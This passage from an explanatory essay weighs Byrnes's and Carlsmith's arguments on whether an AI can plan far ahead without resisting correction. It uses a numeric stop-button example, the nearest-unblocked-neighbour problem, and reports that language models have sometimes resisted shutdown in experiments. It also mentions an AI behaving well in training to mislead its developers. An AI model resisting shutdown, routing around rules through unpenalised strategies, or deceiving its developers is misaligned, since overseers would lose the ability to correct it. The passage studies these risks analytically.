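A later critic argued that MIRI had tried much harder and more concretely than Byrnes, and had failed. The critic wanted Byrnes to define "the humans will remain in control" mathematically, at least for a toy world. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write down a fuzzy learned concept such as going to a football game, although brains use such concepts all the time. He had meant to rebut an argument that this line of research can't succeed, not to offer a finished plan, and he said he had since become somewhat more sceptical of it. The rebuttal succeeds because it shows that planning for the future doesn't by itself imply resisting correction. Whether a trained network's idea of human control would still fit in situations unlike any it has encountered remains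 an open question.

### Motives that apply to actions

Carlsmith goes further than Byrnes in describing how an AI might plan years ahead without resisting correction. In his account, a motive is non-consequentialist if it concerns an action's properties rather than its results. Someone with this kind of motive against lying won't tell one lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five later. An AI with the same attitude to instructions would reject any action that doesn't follow them. It would accept a shutdown even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

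Such an AI could still pursue a distant outcome if instructed to. Carlsmith compares it with a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it. If its makers then told it to stop, following instructions would require stopping. So he accepts premises 1 and 2 for at least some useful AI systems, but denies that their goals have to apply in every context. This also limits premise 4, because the ability to plan may carry over to new situations even if a fixed goal does not. He rejects premise 5 as a firm prediction, though he takes seriously the idea that advanced minds have a strong tendency to go their own way.

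He concedes that the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour is a serious worry. An AI forbidden to use one strategy may find the closest one its rules permit and do much the same damage. Suppose the makers of the stop-button AI set a penalty of 0.20 for the one kind of interference they thought of, which lowers that plan's value to 0.65. If another plan has the same effect but falls outside the penalty, it is worth 0.80 after subtracting 0.10 for carrying it out, and the AI prefers it to leaving the button alone.

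The danger grows with the number of strategies available. If a rule has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful strategy, its chance of covering all of them is about 90% when there are 10 and less than 1% when there are 500. A list of forbidden acts might fail in this way, but a general concept of interference probably wouldn't, because an AI that understood what its makers meant by interference could use that understanding to recognise many forms of it. But if the AI's concept differed from theirs, it could miss many forms at once.

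Carlsmith's other main concern is how much weight to give the rule. In the stop-button example, a penalty of 0.14 is enough if success is worth 1. If success were worth 10 and nothing else changed, preventing the stop would gain the AI 0.2 × 9 − 0.05 = 1.75, and the same penalty would be far too small. An absolute prohibition avoids this problem, but an AI that may never take even a tiny risk of breaking a rule can hardly do anything. Carlsmith therefore favours a large but finite weight, which developers would have to get roughly right.

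He thinks this could still work for several reasons. Developers can restrict what an AI can do as well as its goals, leaving it few harmful strategies. This is more realistic for systems of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. He also thinks a rule needs less precision than a goal. A small error in a goal can matter enormously because an AI that maximises the goal searches for the most extreme case, whereas an AI that applies a rule only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Image classifiers similarly label most new pictures of cats correctly, although they don't recognise cats the way people do and they mislabel some specially altered pictures.

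The comparison with image classifiers has a weakness. A planner's search for a high score can favour exactly those actions that the rule wrongly accepts, whereas ordinary pictures of cats aren't chosen to fool the classifier. Carlsmith acknowledges this tension between pursuing an outcome and respecting constraints on how to pursue it. He also warns that an AI might behave well in training in order to mislead its developers about what it will do later, which image classifiers don't do.

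The behaviour of language models up to 2025 provides some evidence for both sides. Carlsmith notes that models have sometimes resisted shutdown in experiments, mostly to pursue goals people can recognise, such as finishing the task or being helpful. The AI in the stop-button example also has the goal of finishing its task, so an ordinary goal can be enough to cause resistance, as premise 5 implies. But he also thinks that models' good behaviour has carried over fairly well to situations outside their training. He expects that AI that followed instructions about as reliably as those chatbots could do a great deal of useful safety research.

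Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shares their alarm about relying on such motives in systems smarter than people. He calls this "extremely dangerous" and wants developers to use earlier AI systems to help find a way to control more precisely what later ones want.
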